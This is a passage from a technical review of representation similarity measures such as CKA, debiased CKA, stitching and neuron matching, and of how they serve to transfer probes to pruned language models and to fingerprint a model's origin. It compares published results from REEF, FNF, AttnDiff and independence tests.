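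PWCCA detected deletions earliest, but it failed the test of ignoring differences that hardly matter to a probe. It measured a larger distance between the layer 7s of two BERT models than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model.

Ding and colleagues then turned both tests into benchmarks. They took the representation with the highest probe accuracy as a reference and checked whether representations with lower accuracy were further from it. They recommended Procrustes distance because it performed consistently well.

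*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) repeated the tests on image classifiers, using ResNets, vision transformers and three datasets, and questioned that recommendation. The table gives the range of rank correlations between each measure and the difference in probe accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Deleting components | Changing layer and random start |
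|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes | 0.72 to 0.86 | about 0 to 0.99 |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 0.75 to 0.91 | about 0 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, accuracy of the stitched network | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

Procrustes distance worked very well on some networks and not at all on others. The accuracy of a directly matched network was the most dependable measure. This makes sense because that accuracy depends on whether the later layers can still use the activations, not just on how much of the variance the map reproduces. But the later layers perform the network's own task, so a probe for something else might fail even when this accuracy is high.

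These correlations come from large collections of representations, some of them severely damaged. They show that a similarity score tends to fall as probe accuracy falls, but a developer with one pruned model can't use them to convert a CKA of 0.95 into an expected accuracy.

### The dispute over stitching

Balogh and Jelasity's paper mainly criticizes task-trained stitching. In 2021, Csiszárik et al. and Bansal et al. showed that networks trained for the same task under different conditions could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that successful networks learn functionally similar representations. Judging similarity by the stitched network's accuracy is reasonable for someone who only cares whether a network can do its task.

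Balogh and Jelasity applied two basic checks to similarity measures. In the first, they compared each layer of a network with every layer of the same network. Under a good measure, each layer should be most similar to itself. In the second, they looked for the corresponding layer in a network that differed only in its random initialization.

| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
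|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 13% | 8% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Task-trained stitching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |

Task-trained stitching often scored a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. The detectors could usually distinguish the task-trained map's output from the receiving network's own activations, often perfectly. The map apparently produced unusual activations that still led the later layers to the right class. Maps fitted by directly matching activations mostly produced normal ones when the stitched network worked well.

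I find this criticism convincing when stitching is used to score similarity, but not when it is used to build a working network. A map trained on the task can use the labels to exploit the receiving network, much as an adversarial input does. Balogh and Jelasity add that a bad result is still informative, because if even training on the task can't connect two representations, they are probably incompatible.

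Kornblith and colleagues recommended CKA partly because it could match corresponding layers in networks with different random initializations and widths. In these results, it did so almost perfectly for ResNets but for only 35% of transformer layers. Guessing among the 12 layers would match about 8%. Language models are transformers, so a developer shouldn't rely on CKA alone to find the layer where a probe belongs.

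### How one strong direction can dominate

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare image networks of many widths and depths. In wide or deep networks, a long block of later layers had very high CKA with one another. Narrower networks also showed this block when trained on less data, so it seems to depend on a network's size relative to its training data.

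Nguyen and colleagues traced these high scores to a single direction. In the layers of the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance, and each layer passed it on to the next. When they removed this component from the activations, the block almost disappeared. Their version of the formula shows why:

CKA = (sum of λ_i μ_j (u_i·v_j)² over all i and j) / (√(sum of λ_i²) × √(sum of μ_j²))

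Here λ_i and μ_j are the variances along the two models' principal components, and u_i and v_j describe how the inputs vary along them. If λ_1 and μ_1 are much larger than the other variances, the score is close to (u_1·v_1)², so the other components have little effect on it.

Suppose a model's activations have 1,000 principal components, one with a variance of 1,000 and 999 with a variance of 1. If pruning keeps only the strongest component, it removes about half of the total variance and all but one dimension. By the formula for sliced models, CKA between the original and pruned activations is still √(1,000,000 / 1,000,999), or 0.9995.

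The few very large coordinates in a language model's residual stream can cause the same problem. To check for this, a developer can recompute CKA after removing the strongest components or clipping extreme values. If the score falls sharply, most of the apparent agreement came from those few directions.

Nguyen and colleagues compared networks of different widths and depths and found that corresponding layers outside the blocks were often similar, while the blocks were different in every model. So a change of width doesn't in itself make representations incomparable. But these networks were trained separately, so the result doesn't show how pruning a trained network affects its representations.

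### Wide models and few inputs inflate the scores

CKA remains usable when the width exceeds the number of inputs, but its ordinary form overestimates similarity there. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random activations, which simplifies to

CKA by chance ≈ √( d_A/(d_A + m + 1) × d_B/(d_B + m + 1) )

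If both widths are much larger than the number of inputs, the score approaches 1 because of the diagonals of the two tables. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is large in every model, so the diagonals match even if the other entries don't.

The table applies this formula to widths of 4096 and 2560, as in Llama-2-7B and the larger Sheared-LLaMA model. It also gives the chance levels for CCA (with squared correlations) and for nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10. The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(m − 1).

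| Inputs | CKA | CCA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

With 200 texts, a CKA of 0.94 between these two models would therefore be unremarkable if their activations varied equally in all directions.

Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the chance level for CKA. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly shuffling the inputs of one model:

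average CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (m − 1), with P = (sum of λ_j)² / (sum of λ_j²)

The participation ratio, P, measures the effective number of dimensions. It is about 4 in the example with one dominant component among 1,000. Two such models compared on 1,000 inputs would have a chance similarity score of 0.004. A dominant direction therefore reduces how much chance inflates the score, but it also hides differences in the other directions.

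Murphy and colleagues showed that this inflation matters in practice. They compared two image networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures, and ordinary CKA scores indicated considerable similarity. But when they shuffled the brain recordings, so that each picture was paired with the response to another, the scores hardly changed for fMRI recordings and stayed the same for MEG recordings. Most of the apparent similarity was therefore unrelated to the pictures.

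### Two corrections

Debiased CKA removes the diagonals and adjusts for what remains. It can be slightly negative, and it averages exactly zero over all shufflings of the inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, its typical deviation from zero is √(2/(m(m − 3))) for m inputs, or about 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. In the experiment with brain recordings, debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data, slightly positive for fMRI and absent for MEG.

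Nguyen and colleagues use the same principle to save memory. They compute unbiased estimates of the quantities in the CKA formula on batches of 256 inputs and average them across batches, so the expected result doesn't depend on the batch size. Averaging ordinary CKA over these batches would leave the score as inflated as it is for a single sample of 256 inputs.

The other correction works for any measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the chance level by shuffling:

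1. Compute the similarity score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model and recompute the score. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that about 5% of all these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If s is 0.80 and τ is 0.77, the corrected score is 0.13. Gröger and colleagues found that applying this procedure to CKA closely matches debiased CKA.

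A shuffling test needs enough inputs to work. The four inputs from the earlier example have 24 possible orders, and a third of them give the same CKA as the correct order, 0.99995, so a shuffling test on these inputs could not show that the two representations are related. The average CKA over all 24 orders is 0.34, as the formula from Shi and colleagues predicts.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also inflates the similarity score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be high partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search after each shuffle and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum would leave some of the inflation.

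### A dispute about the corrected scores

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to the claim that models become more alike as they grow more capable. They compared language models with image models on 1,024 pictures and captions. Before correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability was 0.86; afterwards it was 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

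Shi and colleagues dispute the second part. The chance level for CKA depends on a layer's effective number of dimensions, so the shuffled maximum tends to come from the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the models match best. If that level rises quickly with model size, the correction can remove or reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though this evidence is thin because it covers only three model sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

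How the activations were prepared also affected the results. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the rank correlation was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each activation to length 1, and −1.00 when they only scaled. A developer who compares several pruned models should therefore choose the layers and the preparation method in advance. Debiased CKA is the simplest measure for this comparison because its chance level is zero at every layer and its trends changed by at most 0.06 after the shuffling correction.

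Nearest-neighbour overlap has a low chance level, but it depends on the number of inputs. With more inputs, each input's k nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so a high overlap requires the models' representations to match in finer detail. Shi and colleagues increased an image collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures with k fixed at 10, and the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap stayed nearly constant when k grew in proportion to the number of pictures. For language models that differed only in their random initialisation, it hardly fell even with k fixed.

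### Measuring similarity for one probe

These corrections make it easier to tell related models from unrelated ones, but they don't help detect a lost label. For the four inputs and the cut that keeps only the first coordinate, debiased CKA is 0.99996 even though the label is lost. The score is high because a pruned model is related to its parent, and correcting for chance doesn't make the comparison more sensitive to one weak direction.

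A developer can measure that direction separately with the regression on the old probe's scores described earlier. The share of the scores' variance that the regression explains measures similarity for this probe alone. It is 0 for the cut that loses the label and 1 for the cut that keeps it.

Width can inflate this measure too. A regression with 2,560 weights can reproduce the old scores on 1,000 texts perfectly, even if the two models have nothing in common, so the developer has to calculate the explained share on texts that weren't used to fit the regression.

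## Can similarity scores identify a pruned model when a classifier cannot?

Suppose a company publishes a small language model and claims to have trained it from scratch, but another developer suspects that it is a pruned copy of their own open model. The developer needs only one answer about the whole model, whereas a monitor must label every input. A similarity score such as CKA can therefore help trace a model's origin where a classifier can't run, but a high score doesn't make the classifier usable. The probe still has the wrong length, and, as the four-input example showed, CKA can be almost perfect even after pruning has removed the property the probe detects.

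### REEF's results on pruned models

Zhang and colleagues used linear CKA because their classifiers couldn't accept the narrower activations of the Sheared-LLaMA models. Their method, REEF, runs 200 inputs from TruthfulQA through the known model and the suspect model, stores one layer's activations from each, and computes the CKA between them. A high score counts as evidence that the suspect model descends from the known one.

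They first compared Llama-2-7B with its descendants and with unrelated models. Averaged over the layers, the descendants scored 0.9585 and the unrelated models 0.2361. At layer 18 alone the averages were 0.9973 and 0.2223, so they used that layer in their later tests.

The table gives their results for the Sheared-LLaMA models, along with two simpler comparisons, one between the models' weights and one between their outputs.

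| Suspect model | Hidden dimension | REEF | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, just pruned | 2048 | 0.9368 | 0.0000 | 0.9967 |
| 1.3B, retrained | 2048 | 0.9676 | 0.0000 | 0.9999 |
| 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 2048 | 0.9710 | 0.0000 | 0.9999 |
| 2.7B, just pruned | 2560 | 0.9278 | 0.0000 | 0.9967 |
| 2.7B, retrained | 2560 | 0.9701 | 0.0000 | 0.9999 |
| 2.7B, instruction-tuned | 2560 | 0.9991 | 0.0000 | 0.9999 |

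Every REEF score was far above the average for unrelated models, while comparing weights directly failed completely. Comparing outputs worked even better than REEF on these models, so these results alone don't show that activations are needed. REEF did better after heavy fine-tuning. On a descendant trained on another 700 billion tokens, the output comparison's score fell to 0.64, while REEF's stayed at 0.9962.

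The figures for the 2.7B models may be unreliable. The same three numbers appear in the same order elsewhere in the results, for a merged model compared with three large models from other families, so one of the two sets was probably copied by mistake. The 1.3B figures don't have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also pruned Llama-2-7B themselves, without retraining it. In separate tests, they removed up to 90% of its parameters, up to 27 layers and up to 60% of its channels, and they report that REEF still recognised the model. However, the most heavily pruned versions had very high perplexity and could hardly write, so few people would have reason to steal them.

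Multiplying a whole representation by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but scaling its coordinates separately can lower CKA drastically, as the hundredfold stretch did in the four-input example. A theorem in their paper is therefore worded too broadly. It describes CKA as unaffected by "column-wise scaling", which suggests that each coordinate could be multiplied by a different number. The formula beneath it covers only one number for the whole representation, and their experiment likewise multiplied everything by 0.8.

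### Unrelated models can score high too

A score of 0.93 is good evidence only if unrelated models rarely reach it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated REEF's test on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. It again used 200 TruthfulQA inputs and layer 18. The 14 models form 7 related pairs and 84 unrelated ones.

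| Average score | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5 on ordinary CKA, and the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped even after debiasing. For example, base Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with base Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

The small number of inputs explains little of this, since debiasing lowered the average for unrelated models by only 0.07. When Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of the seven base models with random ones, the average debiased score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Some of the similarity therefore comes from processing the same text with a similar architecture, and training adds more. Models trained on similar text apparently come to arrange inputs in similar ways, even when none was copied from another.

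This is why the shuffling correction from the previous section can't solve the problem. Shuffling the inputs gives the score to expect from two models that arrange the texts in unrelated ways, and any two competent language models will score higher. To trace a model's origin, a developer needs the score to expect from two models that different teams trained independently.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, found similar false alarms. They measured a CKA of 0.9071 between ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B, which come from different companies, and 0.8567 between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM4-9B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored lower with its predecessor, Qwen1.5-7B (0.7958). Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, also report that REEF often flags independently trained models. *SELF* instead compares singular values and eigenvalues computed from the attention weights, without using activations.

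### Some pruned models score low

Liu and colleagues also found errors in the other direction. They used four pruning methods to remove half of the parameters from Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-1.5-7B, then compared each pruned model with its original. The last two columns give the scores of their own method, FNF.

| Pruning method | CKA, Llama-2 | CKA, Vicuna | FNF, Llama-2 | FNF, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
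| Wanda, individual weights | 0.9991 | 0.9107 | 0.9451 | 0.9249 |
| Shortened LLaMA, whole layers | 0.9996 | 0.9100 | 0.5965 | 0.9692 |
| FLAP, neurons or channels | 0.8236 | 0.9863 | 0.6172 | 0.9097 |
| Wanda-sp, neurons or channels | 0.2767 | 0.0012 | 0.5007 | 0.6751 |

CKA detected no relation between the models after pruning with Wanda-sp, a structured version of Wanda. FLAP removes the same kinds of parts, yet CKA detected the relation for both models pruned with it, so structured pruning alone doesn't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues suggest that Wanda-sp damages the model by choosing poorly what to remove. Another possible cause is that a single strong direction in the activations can determine almost the whole CKA score. If pruning changes which inputs activate that direction, the score can fall sharply even when much of the rest of the representation is preserved.

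Their second example is Solar-10.7B, whose developers started from Mistral-7B and increased it from 32 layers to 48. Its CKA with Mistral-7B was only 0.3226. However, Mistral-11B, which also reuses Mistral-7B's weights with extra layers, scored 0.9923. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' conclusion that CKA can't recognise models enlarged in this way. Something other than the extra layers must have lowered Solar's score, perhaps further training.

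FNF compares groups of coordinates that tend to be active together. It finds 64 such groups in each model by applying independent component analysis to the model's activations on 10 passages of Wikipedia text. Averaging each group's activity at every token gives 64 curves per model, regardless of width. FNF then correlates every curve in one model with every curve in the other and reports the highest average correlation.

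The method takes the highest of 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations, which will be high partly by luck, as in a search for the best pair of layers. Liu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong, and the Llama-2 model pruned with Wanda-sp exceeds that threshold by less than 0.001. Unrelated models in their tests scored between 0.17 and 0.38, which is reassuring, but there were few such comparisons.

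FNF also gave a moderate score (0.5369) to Qwen2.5-7B and its 3B sibling. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because the models belong to the same family. Tang and colleagues, however, count Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated because neither descends from the other. A method that looks accurate under the first definition can therefore produce false positives under the second.

### Finding the parent among close relatives

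A developer may already know which family a model belongs to and want to know which member was its direct parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested REEF on this task with 34 models. For each of 22 suspect models with a documented parent, REEF ranked up to 19 candidates, including siblings and more distant ancestors. It placed the right parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21.

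Yet REEF did well at the easier task of distinguishing a direct parent from a model of another family, with an AUC of 0.968. A high AUC doesn't mean that the parent will rank first, because a single close relative with a slightly higher score would outrank it.

Zeng and colleagues ranked the right parent first in all 22 cases with a method that does not use activations. They gave each model 971 multiple-choice questions, altered each question in 13 small ways, and recorded how the probabilities of the four answers changed. For each pair of models, they compared the 25 questions on which both models' answer probabilities changed most. The method works at any hidden dimension and requires only the answer probabilities. But 22 cases is a small sample, and they tested the ranking of close relatives, not the effects of pruning.

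### Do the test sets explain the disagreement?

The choice of models explains much of the difference in results. REEF's original comparison used Llama-2-7B as the known model, and unrelated models score low against it. Liu and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B-chat had a CKA of only 0.37 with Amber and 0.42 with OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture but were trained separately. Their cross-family pairs without Llama-2 scored 0.68 to 0.91. Tang and colleagues kept REEF's text, layer and number of inputs, left out Llama-2, and found high scores for every unrelated pair. However, the REEF paper also reports little similarity between two generations of InternLM, so Llama-2 isn't the only model with low scores.

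The gap in similarity scores between related and unrelated models also depends on the input text. In the REEF paper's tests, the gap was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The headline result therefore used both the most favourable text and a favourable known model.

The ranking test differs in a more basic way because it requires REEF to choose between closely related models. REEF was built to separate derived models from unrelated ones, and it still did this well on Zeng and colleagues' models. Its seven mistakes in the ranking test therefore don't contradict the original claim.

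The low scores after Wanda-sp are harder to dismiss. They come from Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna with 50% of their parameters removed, and both models are close to the one on which REEF did best. The REEF paper reports success after a different pruning tool removed up to 90% of parameters. The pruning method, the text or the preparation of the activations might explain the difference. Nobody appears to have run the same test on both pruning methods, so how often CKA misses a pruned model is still unknown.

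### Fingerprints from attention and from change between layers

Other recent methods look for something that survives pruning better than the activations of one layer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, measure how a model redirects its attention when one word reverses the meaning of a sentence, for instance when "never" becomes "always" in a statement about parallel lines. The method has four steps:

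1. Run 60 pairs of such prompts through each model and record how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, for every attention head.
2. Subtract one prompt's attention matrix from the other's.
3. Keep the three largest singular values of each difference, which summarise how much the attention changed.
4. Put these numbers in a table with one row per pair of prompts and compare the two models' tables with CKA.

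A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 3,072 numbers per row. Pruning heads or layers shortens the rows, but CKA can compare tables whose rows differ in length. The hidden dimension does not directly affect their length, because the table contains no entries from the residual stream.

The six Sheared-LLaMA models scored between 0.9879 and 0.9952 against Llama-2-7B, and unrelated models generally stayed below 0.22. With 15 or fewer prompt pairs, however, unrelated models scored high. The REEF scores listed beside these match those in the earlier REEF paper to four decimal places and probably come from it, so the comparison is less independent than it looks.

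Tang and colleagues fingerprint a model by recording how strongly each layer changes the activation, how this change differs from that of the neighbouring layer, and how far the activation has moved from its starting point. None of these quantities requires matching the coordinates of two models, so the hidden dimensions may differ. Tang and colleagues say the method withstands pruning, fine-tuning, quantization and merging. Their main illustration, a plot of 56 models from seven families, is weaker evidence for pruning than for the other changes because it includes fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled descendants but no pruned ones.

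Someone who wants to hide a model's origin may try to change whatever a fingerprint measures. In a small experiment, the AttnDiff paper found that training a model against known prompts lowered its score mostly on those prompts. Examiners therefore have good reason to keep some prompts secret and replace them after use.

### One threshold, very different error rates

To turn a score into a verdict, an examiner needs a threshold. The AttnDiff paper tested several on 36 descendants of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. Converted into numbers of models, the results for REEF are as follows:

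| Threshold | Descendants recognised, of 36 | Unrelated models flagged, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 23 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff recognised all 36 descendants but also flagged 8 unrelated models. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated these false positives but reduced the number of descendants recognised to 28. Across all thresholds, the two methods were almost equal, with an AUC of 0.988 for AttnDiff and 0.987 for REEF.

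A threshold of 0.50 looks safe for REEF here because it flags none of the unrelated models. On the models that Tang and colleagues tested, the same threshold would flag all 84 unrelated pairs. An examiner testing a new family of models cannot tell from the score alone which of these situations applies.

### Matching neurons between MLPs of unequal size

A statistical test can avoid this problem if it produces a p-value, which is the probability that independent models would give a result at least as extreme. If an examiner flags every pair with a p-value below 0.01, about 1% of independent pairs will be false alarms, whatever family the models come from.

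Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built such tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to check whether two models began training from separate random weights. Two models count as independent if their starting weights were independent, even if they were trained on the same data.

The simplest tests, for models with the same architecture, use the fact that the order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. Before training, every order is equally likely, and ordinary training methods treat all neurons alike, so neuron 500 of one model has no special reason to resemble neuron 500 of an independent model. But it usually does resemble neuron 500 of a fine-tuned copy. To get an exact p-value, researchers can shuffle the neurons of one model many times and check whether the original order fits the other model better than the shuffled orders do.

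Comparison with shuffled copies can also make a measure work when a fixed threshold fails. Earlier researchers had found that the distance between two models' weights was sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared this distance with the distances for 99 shuffled copies, and the comparison identified every related pair among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture.

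Pruning breaks this test, because a removed neuron shifts the positions of those after it and the two MLPs no longer have the same size. Zhu and colleagues therefore match the neurons first. In the MLP formula at the start, each neuron has one column in U and one in G, so it computes two numbers for every token. The test uses them separately:

1. Run the same text through both models. For every neuron, record the list of numbers it computes with G, one per token.
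2. Pair each neuron of the smaller MLP with a neuron of the larger one so that the paired lists are as similar as possible overall.
3. Repeat the pairing with the numbers computed with U.
4. Measure how well the two pairings agree, using a rank correlation, and convert it into a value that should behave like a p-value.

The lists have one entry per token, so their length doesn't depend on the hidden dimension or on the size of the MLP.

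Suppose a parent MLP has five neurons and the pruned one keeps neurons 1, 3 and 4. Both pairings should then match the pruned neurons to (1, 3, 4), giving a correlation of 1. For an unrelated model, one pairing might give (4, 1, 3) and the other (2, 5, 1), with a correlation of −0.5. Three neurons are too few for a reliable test, because the pairings often agree by chance. With 8,192 neurons, a chance correlation is typically about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence that the models are related.

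### Which neurons of Llama 3.1 8B survived

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta made by pruning the 8B model. They compared each of the 32 MLPs in the larger model with each of the 28 in the smaller one and counted a match if the test's value was below 0.0001. If the values are true p-values, 896 comparisons of independent MLPs would produce about 0.09 false matches on average. The matches showed which layers of the 8B model Meta had probably used to initialise the layers of the 3B model.

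The pairing also shows which neurons probably survived. In the first MLP, the partners of the 3B model's 8,192 neurons are spread throughout the parent's 14,336, so Meta didn't simply keep the first 8,192.

The researchers found matching layers for the Sheared-LLaMA models too, and for a version of Llama 3.1 that NVIDIA had pruned by removing layers.

### How well calibrated is the test?

The p-values are exact only for models with the same architecture, and only if training treated all neurons alike. Zhu and colleagues have not proved that the matching test gives exact p-values, so they tested it on 141 independent pairs of models. Its p-values for these pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models. For every related pair, the value was smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁷.

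They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of the training text. A similarity score could easily mistake these models for related ones. The matching test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 at four points during training. The last value is low, but four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about 10% of the time.

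This evidence doesn't cover MLPs of different sizes, which pruning can produce, because all 141 pairs come from the 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. There are also too few pairs to check whether a value below 0.0001 really occurs only once in 10,000 independent comparisons. The test seems well calibrated, but an examiner shouldn't take the tiny values for pruned models as literal probabilities.

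A very small value doesn't prove that anyone copied particular neurons, either. Zhu and colleagues replaced individual MLPs in Vicuna with ones twice as wide, trained from random weights to reproduce the old MLPs' outputs. The test still detected the relationship with Llama-2-7B at each replaced layer, so new neurons can evidently become similar enough to old ones to be matched with them. Direct inheritance is the more likely explanation for Llama-3.2-3B because Meta has said it pruned the model.

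The test also does not show which model was copied from the other. Two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor are as dependent as a parent model and its child, so an examiner needs other evidence, such as release dates, to establish the direction of copying.

Neuron matching is more useful than a CKA score to a developer who wants to reuse an old probe. If the probe reads MLP neurons, the list of surviving neurons shows which of its weights to keep. If it reads the residual stream, the matched layers show where to attach it, whereas CKA often matches the wrong layers in transformers. But neuron matching doesn't show how the 3072 entries in the pruned model's residual stream correspond to the parent's 4096, so the developer would still need a learned map or a new probe. No published experiment appears to have used neuron matching to move either kind of probe.
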